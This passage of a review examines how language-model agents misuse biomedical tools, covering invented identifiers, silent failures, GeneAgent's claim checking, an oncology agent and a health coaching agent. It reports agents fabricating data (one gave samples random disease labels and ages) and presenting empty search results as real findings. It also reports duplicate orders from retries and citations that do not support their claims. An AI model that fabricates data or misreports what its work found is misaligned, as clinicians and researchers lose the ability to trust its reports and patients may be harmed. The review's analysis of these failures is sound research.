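A model can also invent what it sends to a tool. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent that answered questions about a simulated aircraft parts factory. When a user asked about defects at the bonding station, the model searched for station `BOND-1`. The search ran normally but found nothing, because the station's identifier was `S4`. The model reported that bonding quality was excellent, although the station had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

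Chethan then tested the model, Qwen3-32B, with 72 questions about six simulated industries. When it could write any text as an identifier, it invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%). The paper is inconsistent about how many of the empty results came from invented identifiers, but only 14 calls returned the right data. When the tools accepted only identifiers from a list, such as `S1` to `S6`, the model invented none and all 72 calls were correct.

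The program rejects any identifier that isn't on the list, so the number of invented identifiers had to drop to zero. The restricted version also gave the model information about each station, but Chethan expects the list alone would have removed most of the errors. Even with the list, a model could still choose `S3` when it needs `S4`.

The same thing could happen if a researcher asks which variants of a gene cause disease and the model writes the gene's Ensembl identifier from memory. These identifiers consist of "ENSG" and eleven digits, so they are easy to imitate. If no gene has the invented number, the search may return an empty list, and the model may report that the gene has no known disease variants. With an invented patient number, it might report that a patient has no recorded allergies. Such statements are true of some genes and patients, so a reader could not detect the mistake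 from the answer alone.

An invented identifier can also belong to a real record. *Multiple Confabulations Found in Bioinformatics Tasks* reports that when free language models converted gene identifiers, their wrong answers were mostly identifiers of other genes and only sometimes identifiers that don't exist. Checking the answers against a list of valid identifiers would have missed most of these errors.

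Gurram tested how a wrong input affects the final answer by replacing one input in a model's first call with a valid but wrong one, such as another patient's identifier or a related drug. Among runs where the altered call returned no error message, the share of wrong answers rose from 26% to 71%. It was rare for a model to detect the problem and repeat the call with the right input.

Restricting the allowed values works best for inputs with few options, such as the species, the database or a unit of measurement. In an example from *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents (2026)*, a chemistry tool rejected the temperature unit "C" and returned the permitted units. The agent then sent "degree Celsius".

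No prompt could list 1.4 billion variant numbers, but a wrapper could accept only identifiers that the user typed or that an earlier search returned. This would block identifiers that the model recalled from memory, even those that belong to real records. Neither Chethan nor Gurram tested such a rule.

### What biomedical tests have measured

None of the main experiments so far used a real biomedical database. Medicine is only one of the 16 settings in Sethi and colleagues' benchmark and one of the five subjects in Soni's. Gurram's patients and drugs are synthetic, and Chethan's factories are simulated. The experiments show that models sometimes invent values and inputs, and that invention can become more likely when a tool's output doesn't show that it failed. Both findings should apply to biomedical tools, because the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject, but the percentages may be quite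 different.

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, measured how often models invent identifiers. They gave hospital discharge summaries to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked for the matching codes from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms. Without tools, 11% to 19% of the codes the models wrote did not exist in the US edition. The models had the most trouble with abbreviations for blood measurements, such as MCV (the average size of red blood cells). GPT-5.2 sometimes gave codes from a different vocabulary.

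Born and colleagues then used a search to find five candidate codes for each phrase, and the model chose one. GPT-5.2 invented no codes in this test, and each Claude model invented one. But the models often chose a real code that was wrong. The share of Claude Opus's codes that were correct fell from 68% to 20%, perhaps because the right code was often missing from the five candidates. Another measure, which gives rare concepts as much weight as common ones, rose from 9% to 15%. KIRI, a specialised program that matches phrases against a dictionary, invented no codes and got 77% right, though it had the advantage of training on similar summaries.

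The accuracy comparison is biased because Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, and the company's software produced many of the reference answers. The bias doesn't affect the count of nonexistent codes.

A much simpler check would have caught most of the invented codes. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit calculated from the others, and models usually get it wrong. Based on Born and colleagues' figures, at least 96% of the distinct nonexistent codes broke the vocabulary's formatting rules, mostly in this digit. Identifiers without a check digit, such as NCBI's gene numbers, can't be checked this way.

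ChatGPT-4o did worse with the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of the signs of genetic disease. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, it described patients from photographs and produced 117 terms with identifiers. Sixty-seven of the identifiers were wrong, and 40 of the terms could not be found in the catalogue.

Agents that query patient records can mistake the result of a faulty search for a real finding, as the model that searched for `BOND-1` did. *ART (2026)* describes agents reporting that a patient had no recent potassium result when the record contained one, probably because the query filtered dates wrongly or was incomplete. In *EHR-MCP (2025)*, by contrast, a model chose the expected tools and appropriate inputs for every task. The tools took only a few simple inputs, such as a patient number and a range of dates.

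Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, deliberately caused six kinds of tool failure in simulated patient records, including outdated results and results from the wrong patient. Nine versions of mostly small open models failed on 32% to 68% of the faulty runs, even though they could do the same tasks when the tools worked. These rates count honest admissions of failure as well as fabrications.

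MedGuard, a program that checks replies against the patient record, raised success on these tasks by 14 to 47 percentage points. In one fault, the server saves a new order but loses the confirmation. With Qwen3-8B, simply retrying created a duplicate order in 51 of 60 cases. MedGuard created none because it checked for the order before retrying. But MedGuard also replaced detailed error messages with a general one. In another set of tasks, Qwen3.5-9B then kept repeating invalid requests, and its successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732.

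Some of the clearest biomedical fabrications come from long data analyses. *GenoMAS (2025)* describes an agent that couldn't read the patient information in two gene expression datasets on atherosclerosis. In one, it randomly labelled 40% of the samples as coming from patients with the disease and gave everyone a random age between 40 and 80. Any link it then found between a gene and atherosclerosis would have been due to chance. The agent did record in its notes that the data were synthetic, and the developers saw this behaviour in only these two datasets. They suggest forbidding invented labels and marking unreadable data as unavailable.

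Short tests may not predict how often a model invents data. Grok 4.3 had the best overall score on ToolFailBench and almost never added invented data. In *OmicsBench (2026)*, which tests agents on long bioinformatics analyses, synthetic or placeholder results accounted for 20% of Grok 4.3's failures, compared with at most 7% for any other agent. A long analysis has many points at which a step can fail, and the agent still has to deliver a result.

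## GeneAgent: checking a model's claims against curated databases

Another way to deal with invented answers is to have a model write its answer first and then check each statement against a database. *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from a team at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), does this when describing what groups of genes do. In tests on more than a thousand gene sets, its answers improved slightly on average, but the checks sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

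### Naming what a group of genes does

Many experiments produce a list of genes. A biologist might find that 20 genes are more active in drug-resistant tumour cells than in sensitive ones. Biologists use gene set analysis to work out what such genes do together, such as repairing DNA or making proteins.

The standard method is enrichment analysis. Curators have listed the genes involved in known processes, in collections such as Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome. A program tests whether the new list overlaps one of these more than chance would predict. Suppose that a process involves K of the N known genes and the new list has n genes. The chance that a random list would contain at least k genes from the process is:

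P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), summed over i from k to n

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 100 of 12,120 known genes belong to a process, a random list of 20 genes would contain three or more of them about once in 1,800 tries.

This method can return only processes that someone has already listed. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, therefore asked language models to name gene sets directly. GPT-4 suggested a function similar to the curated name for 73% of the Gene Ontology sets they tested. But a model can assign a gene a function it doesn't have.

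### Draft, check and revise

GeneAgent runs on a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The model first drafts a name for the process and several paragraphs about the genes. It then turns the name into claims and sends the genes in each claim to one or more of four interfaces, which cover 18 databases. Two interfaces run enrichment analysis and return the five best matches. The others provide gene records, PubMed articles, and data on diseases and protein interactions.

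GPT-4 reads the replies, labels each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted, and revises the draft. It then checks the paragraphs in the same way, which tests the name a second time, and writes the final version.

An earlier version of the paper *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) includes the evidence for a gene set containing AKT1, CTNNB1, EGF, EGFR, NF2 and PTEN. The set's curated name is "Neg Regulation EGFR". EGFR is a receptor that makes cells grow when the protein EGF binds to it.

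| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Draft name | "EGFR Signaling Pathway Regulation" |
| Claim | These genes regulate EGFR signalling |
| Database reply | The top matches include endometrial, prostate and breast cancer, and stem cell pathways |
| Verdict | Not directly supported |
| Final name | "Cell Proliferation and Adhesion Regulation" |

The check made the answer worse, lowering the name's similarity to the curated name from 0.739 in the draft to 0.470 in the final version. Nothing in the reply contradicted the draft, because cancers often involve these genes and the cancer pathways include EGFR signalling. A separate entry for EGFR signalling may have ranked sixth or lower, in which case GPT-4 never received it. The model seems to have treated the entry's absence from a short list as evidence against the claim.

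### Scores with and without checking

Wang and colleagues tested GeneAgent on 1,106 gene sets from Gene Ontology, NeST (a collection of protein groups from cancer research) and MSigDB (a general collection of gene sets). They compared it with the same GPT-4 model, given the same drafting prompt but no checks. To stop GeneAgent from looking up the answers, they removed the enrichment tool g:Profiler for the Gene Ontology sets and MSigDB's own data for the MSigDB sets. The table gives the average similarity between the generated and curated names, measured with MedCPT, the model that BioTool also uses for scoring.

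| Source | Gene sets | GPT-4 alone | GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 1,000 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| NeST | 50 | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| MSigDB | 56 | 0.722 | 0.736 |

The gain over all the sets is a little under 0.02, but it is larger among the best names. GeneAgent produced 170 names with a similarity above 0.9, compared with 104 for GPT-4 alone, and 15 exact matches compared with three. GeneAgent's scores also varied more on the Gene Ontology and MSigDB sets, as they would if checking improved many names and made others worse.

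Similarity measures hallucination only indirectly, because a name can be too broad without being false. Among the Gene Ontology names that scored between 0.7 and 0.9, about three quarters were closer to a broader term than to the curated term.

Two other results may be partly circular. In one, GPT-4 listed processes for the MSigDB sets. When it could read GeneAgent's verification reports, 80.7% of those processes matched terms that g:Profiler had found significant, compared with 56.0% without the reports. But GeneAgent could also use g:Profiler to produce the reports, so GPT-4 may have been copying the matching terms from them.

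The other is a trial on seven gene sets from mouse melanoma cells. Two experts, who didn't know which system wrote each answer, rated GeneAgent's answers as more relevant and comprehensive. GeneAgent matched the reference name exactly on two sets, including "Rap1 signaling pathway". However, the reference names came from KEGG, which GeneAgent could query, and Wang and colleagues don't mention blocking that access. On a set of 49 ribosome genes, GeneAgent's answer covered only 13 and left out the genes for mitochondrial ribosomes.

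### The review of 132 claims

GeneAgent made 15,903 claims in the main test. GPT-4 labelled 84% of the checked claims as supported, 1% as partly supported and 8% as refuted. The other 7% got no clear verdict. GeneAgent revised its output for 703 of the 794 gene sets in which at least one claim lacked full support.

To check these verdicts, Wang and colleagues randomly chose ten NeST gene sets, with 132 claims. Reviewers judged 122 of the verdicts (92%) correct. If the claims were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 96%, but claims about the same gene set probably share errors, so the real uncertainty is larger. The sample also differs from the full test, since GPT-4 had refuted 21% of the sampled claims.

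For the 92% figure, reviewers judged whether each verdict fitted the evidence that GeneAgent had retrieved, not whether the claim was true. If a query missed the relevant record, a wrong refutation could still count as correct. The rejection of the EGFR name might well have passed this review.

In its press release, NIH (2025) described the reviewers as two human experts. According to the author contributions in the preprint, two authors annotated the verification data, and one of them, Zhizheng Wang, had helped build the system. The evidence would be stronger if outside reviewers checked the claims directly against the literature.

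### Testing an answer instead of finding one

GeneGPT needs a database reply to answer a question, so a bad query usually produces a wrong answer or none. GeneAgent queries databases to check an answer it already has, so a bad query can make it discard a true claim or keep a false one that appears to have passed a check.

GeneAgent replaced a reasonable name in this way for a set of genes that respond to androgens (male hormones). GPT-4's draft name concerned prostate cancer progression, and the first check supported it. The second check could not fully verify that KLK2 and KLK3 are well-known markers of prostate cancer. KLK3 carries the instructions for PSA, the protein that the standard prostate cancer blood test measures, so the claim was true for KLK3. GeneAgent still changed the name to "Cytoplasmic Protein Interaction and Regulation", which could describe thousands of genes.

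The opposite happened with the gene set DDC, TH and SCN2B, whose curated name is "response to pyrethroid", a type of insecticide. GPT-4 called the set "Catecholamine Biosynthesis", meaning the production of dopamine and related chemicals. The databases linked DDC and TH to this process but not SCN2B, and GPT-4 noted the gap but still labelled the claim as supported. SCN2B should have been a clue, because it codes for part of a sodium channel and pyrethroids act on these channels. The test's design may have contributed to the error, since g:Profiler was unavailable for Gene Ontology sets.

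Checking is more useful when the model makes more mistakes. If 90 of 100 claims are true and a checker judges 92% of both true and false claims correctly, it removes about nine false claims but also rejects seven true ones. If a better model gets 98 claims right, the same checker removes about two false claims and rejects eight true ones. Better models therefore need more accurate checkers, or a rule that requires another search before the model rewrites a rejected claim.

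### Claims that the databases do not cover

Databases have much more information about some genes than others. *HypoGeneAgent* (2025) notes that pathway collections can lag years behind research and have gaps for poorly studied genes. A true claim about an obscure gene is therefore more likely to fail a check than one about a well-studied gene. Genes such as AKT1 appear in so many pathways that a check may find some support for almost any claim about them. Repeated checking could push answers towards well-studied genes, although biologists often turn to a language model because the known pathways don't explain their gene list. Wang and colleagues don't report verdicts separately for well-studied and obscure genes, so the size of this effect is unknown.

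Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, tested a program that splits medical answers into claims and checks them against retrieved articles and a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which drugs treat which diseases. One graph covered 62.7% of the pairs of terms in the claims, and BioPortal, a larger collection, covered 94.2%. The program labelled 29.2% of claims as contradicted without a graph, 34.2% with the smaller graph and 25.2% with BioPortal. Ji and colleagues attribute the increase with the smaller graph to false contradictions where it lacked the relevant facts.

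The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is doubtful. The printed results for the three models average only about 20%, 21% and 15%, and for one model the smaller graph halved the rate. The two graphs also used different scoring methods. On claims where the verdict changed, Ji and colleagues report that people agreed with 69.8% of the new verdicts and 63.4% of the old ones. These figures can't both be right, because a person can't agree with two opposite verdicts on the same claim.

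To deal with poor coverage, they let the graph override the articles only when the two strongly disagree. This would catch the false claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections if the retrieved articles did not mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous reaction. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) takes the simpler precaution of scoring only claims whose terms it can match to its graph with high confidence.

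A database can also be wrong. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, compared a graph called PrimeKG with prescriptions from 183,950 hospital admissions. PrimeKG lists the blood thinner fondaparinux as unsafe for patients with heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous reaction to another blood thinner, although the drug is a standard treatment for that condition. A check against PrimeKG would therefore reject a correct statement about this treatment. The model Du and colleagues tested followed entries that contradicted the prescriptions about as readily as entries that agreed with them.

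In another of their tests, a model queried PrimeKG to decide whether a drug and a disease were linked through a protein. It recognised only 34% of the real links, often because it took a failed search as evidence that no link existed. GeneAgent seems to have made the same mistake with the EGFR name.

### One model writes both the claims and the queries

Wang and colleagues argue that curated databases prevent the overconfidence that arises when a model checks its answer against its own memory, but this is only partly true of GeneAgent. The records are independent of GPT-4, but GPT-4 writes the claims, chooses the databases and genes to query, and interprets the replies. If it leaves a doubtful statement out of the claims, no database tests that statement. It can also overlook a gene that doesn't fit, as it did with SCN2B.

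*PathGround* (Ye, 2026) uses a fixed program instead. The program tests whether a named pathway exists in KEGG or Reactome, whether it contains at least three of the input genes, and whether that overlap is neither trivial nor likely to be due to chance. On 229 artificial gene sets, GPT-4.1 without tools named a real pathway in 96.7% of its claims, but the input genes supported only 70.8%. Pathways picked at random from the databases always passed the existence check, though the genes supported fewer than 5% of them. A checker that only looks up names would therefore miss most of the errors.

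One set contained 15 genes from the TCA cycle, which cells use to release energy, and a few immune genes. GPT-4.1 included "Interferon Signaling" in its answer, although only two of the genes belong to that pathway. Unsupported answers were mostly familiar pathways such as MAPK and p53 signalling, and GPT-4.1 explained them as cautiously as it did supported answers. When Ye changed only the order of the genes, just 27% of the shuffled lists produced the same set of pathways.

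A fixed rule also has weaknesses. Requiring two genes instead of three raised GPT-4.1's supported share to 84.6%, and requiring five lowered it to 49.9%. A three-gene set like the pyrethroid one can pass only if all three genes belong to the pathway. The rule would have correctly rejected "Catecholamine Biosynthesis", but it would also reject a correct name if the database had omitted one of the genes. Ye proposes auditing systems like GeneAgent with the same program to see whether their checks improve the support for an answer or only its vocabulary.

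*Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that divides the work of interpreting genetic variants differently. Fixed programs do the scientific analysis, the language model plans the investigation, and the system looks for evidence against its own conclusions. GeneAgent lacks this last step, which might have drawn more attention to SCN2B.

### Using databases earlier

A model can also consult databases before it drafts an answer. In *BIOGEN* (2025), which interprets gene activity in drug-resistant bacteria, retrieval from PubMed and UniProt reduced a small model's hallucination rate from 10% to zero. This rate counts outputs that lack verifiable identifiers, so a real article cited for the wrong claim might not be counted. Adding models that criticised the draft couldn't lower the rate further, but it improved how well the evidence supported individual claims. GeneAgent's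 main comparison doesn't include a GPT-4 given the database results before drafting, so it can't show whether checking a draft works better than looking things up first.

Another option is to fine-tune the model. The fine-tuned models in *BRAINCELL-AID* (2025) scored 14% higher than GeneAgent on word overlap with the curated descriptions of human gene sets. Their training on Gene Ontology terms probably taught them the curators' wording as well as the biology.

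A program can also use a database to choose between several answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. *CellTypeAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to identify cells from their most active genes. A language model suggests three cell types, and a program ranks them using the model's order and gene activity data from CELLxGENE, a database of over 41 million cells. In one example from human fat tissue, the model suggested fibroblasts, pericytes and fat cells, in that order. The database alone could not clearly separate pericytes from mural and muscle cells, but pericytes, the correct answer, ranked first among the model's three suggestions.

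Across 303 cell types from 36 tissues, the model and database together agreed with human experts more often than either alone. Giving the model summaries from NCBI's Gene database before it made its suggestions lowered the scores, apparently because the model relied too heavily on the supplied text. The program only reorders the model's three suggestions, so a confident wrong verdict cannot remove the right cell type, but the database also cannot add it if the model left it out.

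## An oncology agent that combines a general model with imaging models and databases

Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, built a cancer agent that uses medical imaging models to find facts about individual patients, such as how much a tumour has grown since the last scan. GeneAgent can look up what a gene does, but no public database records such facts about a patient. A text-only version of GPT-4 from early 2024 coordinates the work.

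### Tools and guidelines

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Vision | Writes a report on a CT or MRI image |
| MedSAM | Outlines a tumour in an image, which gives its area |
| Three slide models | Predict from a microscope image of tumour tissue whether the tumour has a KRAS mutation, a BRAF mutation or microsatellite instability (a sign of faulty DNA repair) |
| OncoKB | Lists drugs for specific cancer mutations, with the strength of the evidence |
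| PubMed and Google | Find articles and web pages |
| Calculator | Does basic arithmetic |

In the agent's first stage, GPT-4 decides which tools to call and in what order. In the second, a program searches a collection of about 6,800 guidelines and other medical documents, whichever tools GPT-4 chose. GPT-4 splits the request into as many as 12 narrower questions, the program finds relevant passages for each, and GPT-4 writes an answer with citations.

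The 20 test patients are fictional, and most have cancers of the digestive system. Their scans and tissue slides come from real people. Each request has three or four parts on average.

### Patient X, from the first call to the recommendation

The description of patient X includes two genetic changes, the BRAF mutation V600E and a fusion of the genes CD74 and ROS1. The table lists GPT-4's calls, some of which may have run at the same time.

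| Tool | What GPT-4 sent | What it needed from the reply |
|---|---|---|
| MedSAM | The scans and the location of the tumour | The tumour's area in each scan |
| Calculator | The areas | The change in size, a factor of 3.89 |
| OncoKB | BRAF V600E and CD74–ROS1 | Drugs that target these changes |
| PubMed and Google | Search terms | Recent evidence on treatment |
| Slide models | The location of the slide data and the mutations to test for | A yes or no for each mutation, with a probability |

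The patient's description gave the tumour's location, so GPT-4 didn't have to find it. It worked out which scan came first from the dates in the file names. After the guideline search, it pointed out that the slide results disagreed with the reported mutations. It recommended a genetic test to settle the question and outlined treatment options based on the results. The disagreement presumably concerned BRAF, because the slide models can't detect a CD74–ROS1 fusion.

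This is a good response to conflicting evidence, and GPT-4 did the same for patient D. However, Ferber and colleagues name X and D as the patients for whom the user prompted the agent to use tools, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 would have checked a reported mutation without that prompt.

### What the percentages count

The headline figures are correct, but two of them measure something different from what the abstract suggests.

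| Reported figure | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 56 of 64 | Required tool calls that GPT-4 made and that ran |
| 91.0% | 223 of 245 | Correct statements in the answers |
| 87.2% with tools, 30.3% without | 95 and 33 of 109 | Items the experts expected that appeared in the answers |
| 75.5% | 194 of 257 | Citations that supported the statement |

The abstract reports that the agent reached correct conclusions in 91.0% of cases, but that figure is a share of 245 statements, about 12 for each of the 20 patients. Of the other 22 statements, 16 were wrong and six were potentially harmful, for example because they recommended an unsuitable treatment. Those six could concern anywhere from one to six patients.

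The abstract calls the third measure "decision-making accuracy", while the results section calls it completeness. For each patient, the experts listed specific treatments and tests in advance, such as the drug combination "FOLFOX and bevacizumab", then counted how many of them the answer included. An answer can score well on this measure and still contain a harmful suggestion.

Four cancer specialists judged the answers by majority vote, with ties going to the worse verdict. The paper's introduction describes this evaluation as blinded, but according to its methods section, the investigators knew which system they were assessing. GPT-4 answered each case once. When it refused to discuss a medical image, Ferber and colleagues discarded the run and started again, so the results exclude these refusals.

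Most of the faulty citations (59 of 63) were to passages unrelated to the statement, even though GPT-4 had compared its sentences with their sources. Newer agents make the same kind of error. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations by biomedical agents and found that only 0.7% led to no real paper. A language model judged that 15.9% of the rest didn't support the claim, and a second model put the figure at 10.6%. In one example, an agent gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine but cited the identifier of an eye study that never mentions vaccines.

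### Calls that failed and calls that GPT-4 never made

Ferber and colleagues also ran the cases with each of two open models as coordinator, using a slightly shorter prompt. The counts for the open models are calculated from the reported percentages.

| | GPT-4 | Llama-3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required call ran | 56 | 25 | 5 |
| Required call failed | 0 | 27 | 32 |
| Required call never made | 8 | 12 | 27 |
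| Unneeded call failed | 2 | 62 | not given |

GPT-4's only errors on required calls were eight omissions. These affected at most eight patients, so GPT-4 made every required call for at least 12 of the 20. Its two failed calls were to tools that the patients didn't need, and the data necessary for those tools didn't exist.

The open models often chose the right tool but left out inputs or gave wrong ones, which made the program crash. Llama also ran calculations on meaningless numbers and invented tumour locations. An invented location is more dangerous if it falls inside the image, because MedSAM will probably outline whatever is there and return an area.

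GPT-4 did impressively well at giving the tools correct inputs, but the test made this easy. Each patient's description fitted on one page and contained, or led directly to, everything the tools needed. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that in a hospital the same facts might be scattered over hundreds of documents. GeneGPT did well when the question contained the identifier and badly when it had to work one out, and GPT-4 could likewise do badly when it has to work out the inputs.

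The program already forces the guideline search, and a simple rule that also runs the slide models whenever a patient has a slide on file could prevent many of the omissions. Such a rule may matter more for difficult cases, since Jeong found that agents tend to stop using their tools on the hardest questions. Blocking the tools entirely hardly changed the score of the model most prone to this.

### How a wrong call could harm a patient

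Most errors in this system would not stop the program. If GPT-4 had put patient X's scans in the wrong order, both calls to MedSAM would still have run, and the calculator would have returned 0.26 instead of 3.89. A tumour that had nearly quadrupled in area would appear to have shrunk by 74%, and a doctor might continue a treatment that was failing. The dates in the file names prevent this error only if they are correct.

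A subtler error is to apply the wrong rule to the right numbers. GPT-4 was supposed to judge growth by RECIST, the standard criteria for tumour response to treatment. RECIST uses diameters and generally counts an increase of 20% as progression, but MedSAM's outline gives an area. If a tumour grows from 20 mm to 23 mm across, its diameter has increased by 15%, which RECIST counts as stable, but its area has increased by about 32%, assuming its shape hasn't changed. A model that applied the 20% threshold to the area would report progression, and doctors might stop a drug that was working. This error would not change Patient X's result, because an area 3.89 times larger means that the diameter roughly doubled.

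The OncoKB call can also lead to errors because, as Ferber and colleagues describe it, GPT-4 sends the gene, the kind of change and the specific mutation, but not the type of cancer. GPT-4 then has to pick the right entries from a reply that may cover several cancers. The right drug depends on the cancer. For example, drugs that block BRAF, when used alone, shrink many melanomas with the V600E mutation but few colorectal tumours with it.

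The slide models for KRAS and BRAF were trained on images of colorectal cancer, but the test patients also include people with cancers of the pancreas, liver and bile ducts. If GPT-4 sent a slide from one of these other cancers, the model would still return an answer with a probability. Colorectal tumours with KRAS mutations rarely respond to cetuximab, a common antibody treatment, so a false negative for KRAS could expose a patient to its side effects with little chance of benefit. The test can't measure how often the slide models make such errors, because the slides for the fictional patients come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the public collection on which the researchers also trained the models.

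A laboratory test would reveal a false mutation result if a doctor ordered one, so the agent's advice to confirm patient X's mutations is probably its most important safeguard. But the agent gave this advice after noticing a conflict. It might not do so when a wrong result agrees with the patient's description or when nothing contradicts it.

### Was GPT-4 alone a fair comparison?

GPT-4 alone had the same settings and an instruction to reason step by step, but no tools, images or guidelines. The requests often depended on whether a tumour had grown, which it couldn't know. Sometimes it said that it couldn't solve the case and gave a hypothetical answer, and sometimes it wrongly assumed that the disease had progressed or disappeared. Its score of 30.3% therefore mostly reflects its lack of access to the scans.

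The comparison shows that the complete system is far more useful than a text model, but it provides little evidence about how well GPT-4 coordinates the tools. The gain of 57 percentage points combines the effects of the facts from the images, the drug database, the guidelines and GPT-4's choice of calls. A fairer test of coordination would give GPT-4 the tools' results as written reports and ask for a treatment plan. Another would have a fixed program run every applicable tool and pass GPT-4 the results. If the fixed program did as well as the agent, letting GPT-4 choose the tools would add little benefit and could lead it to omit useful calls.

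The completeness measure also favours specific answers. GPT-4 alone would get no credit for recommending "chemotherapy" in general, although this might be the most honest advice without the scans. Ferber and colleagues measured only completeness for GPT-4 alone, so the study can't show whether the tools reduced the number of harmful statements.

Current general models can read images, so a repeat of the study could give them the scans and slides directly and measure what the specialised imaging models add.

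There is also little evidence outside this study, which *Precision oncology*, a 2026 review, calls the only direct evidence so far for cancer agents that both plan and act. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* describes the system as several cooperating agents, but a single GPT-4 chooses every tool. A later system by Erdur and colleagues, described in *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), uses a similar design for brain scans. A general model directs existing tools to prepare images, outline tumours and measure their volume, without any extra training. According to *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), researchers still test most such systems on simulated patients or past records.

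### Google's personal health agent

Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, compared a coordinator with other designs, which the oncology study did not do. Their agent uses data from Fitbit devices to answer questions about sleep, fitness and blood tests. The coordinator and its three specialists all run on Google's Gemini 2 models, so each specialist is a general model with its own instructions and tools.

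The data specialist plans an analysis and writes code for it. The health specialist searches the web, NCBI and a database of population statistics, and the coaching specialist helps users set goals. If a user asks how to sleep better based on last week's data, the coordinator assigns the question to the coach but first has the data specialist analyse the sleep records. The coach then reviews the combined results before the system replies, partly to avoid asking the user for facts that are already in the data.

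The reports that the agent "beat Gemini" refer mainly to tests of the separate specialists against Gemini models without the added structure.

| Test | Gemini alone | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of analysis plans (out of 100) | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| Checking that there is enough data (out of 100) | 5.3 | 66.5 |
| Code tests passed at the first attempt (%) | 58.4 | 75.5 |
| Medical and fitness exam questions (%) | 81.8 | 83.6 |
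| Health summaries that clinicians found useful (%) | 30 | 65 |

The second row is the most relevant to silent failures, because Gemini alone almost never planned to check whether a user had worn the device often enough to support a conclusion. In the code results, as many as five retries using error messages raised the pass rate only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Most of the remaining failures were presumably programs that ran normally but returned a wrong number.

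The 17% figure comes from five clinicians' review of the health specialist's summaries for 30 people. The clinicians saw potential for mild harm in 15% and for moderate to severe harm in 2%. Diaz (2026), in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, reports this as safety gaps in 17% of summaries. But the 2% is probably a share of the clinicians' individual ratings, because one summary out of 30 is already more than 3%. The paper's main text has no matching figure for Gemini alone, so we can't tell whether the specialist made the summaries safer. The figure also covers only this specialist, while the complete system has a coordinator and two other specialists.

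To test the complete system, 45 people held live conversations with three designs while playing someone with a similar health profile. Three coaching experts rated the transcripts. All three designs used Gemini and had the same data. The last two rows of the table come from a separate set of simulated conversations.

| | Single agent | Three specialists answering in parallel | Specialists with a coordinator |
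|---|---|---|---|
| Users' first choice (%) | 24.4 | 28.9 | 46.7 |
| Experts' first choice (%) | 12.6 | 20.7 | 66.7 |
| Model calls per reply | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Seconds per reply | 36 | 244 | 205 |

These results are much more favourable to coordination than those for Dingent, which did no better than a single assistant with the same model and tools. One reason may be that the judges here rated whole conversations, including how natural and motivating they were, and the experts specialised in fitness and sleep. The single agent also followed an earlier design, so it may have scored lower partly because its coaching instructions were weaker. The parallel system is a better comparison because it also has all three specialists. The experts clearly preferred the coordinated system to the parallel one, but users rated it significantly higher only for data analysis.

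The researchers also told participants to ignore waiting times and added random delays to hide the differences between the systems. In normal use, the coordinated system would take more than three minutes to reply, and the single agent about half a minute. Heydari and colleagues don't count wrong tools, wrong parameters or invented values for the three designs, so the study supports using a coordinator for the quality of conversation but doesn't show how one affects these errors.

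### Should a medical model be the coordinator?

Both systems use a general model as coordinator rather than one with medical training. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) compares seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones.

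The medical and general models in this comparison also differ in age and size, so it does not isolate the effect of medical training. The medical models include Meditron and Med-Alpaca, both from 2023, while the general ones include o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which came out more than a year later. *BRIDGE* (2025), a test on real clinical text, also found that most medical models trail general ones. It attributes this partly to outdated base models and partly to training on research papers instead of patient records.

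Medical training looks more useful when the models compared are otherwise similar. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), medical models consistently beat Llama 2 models of the same size on clinical reasoning. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that MedGemma 27B, a recent medical model from Google, outscored the larger general models Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 on medical exam questions. Medical training probably helps a model of a given size and generation, but a hospital usually has to choose between a small or old medical model and the latest general one.

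In the other widely cited comparison, published in *Nature Medicine*, Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) tested two clinical assistant products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives some of the scores.

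| Test (%) | General models | OpenEvidence | UpToDate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions | 97.4 (Gemini, the best) | 89.6 | 88.4 |
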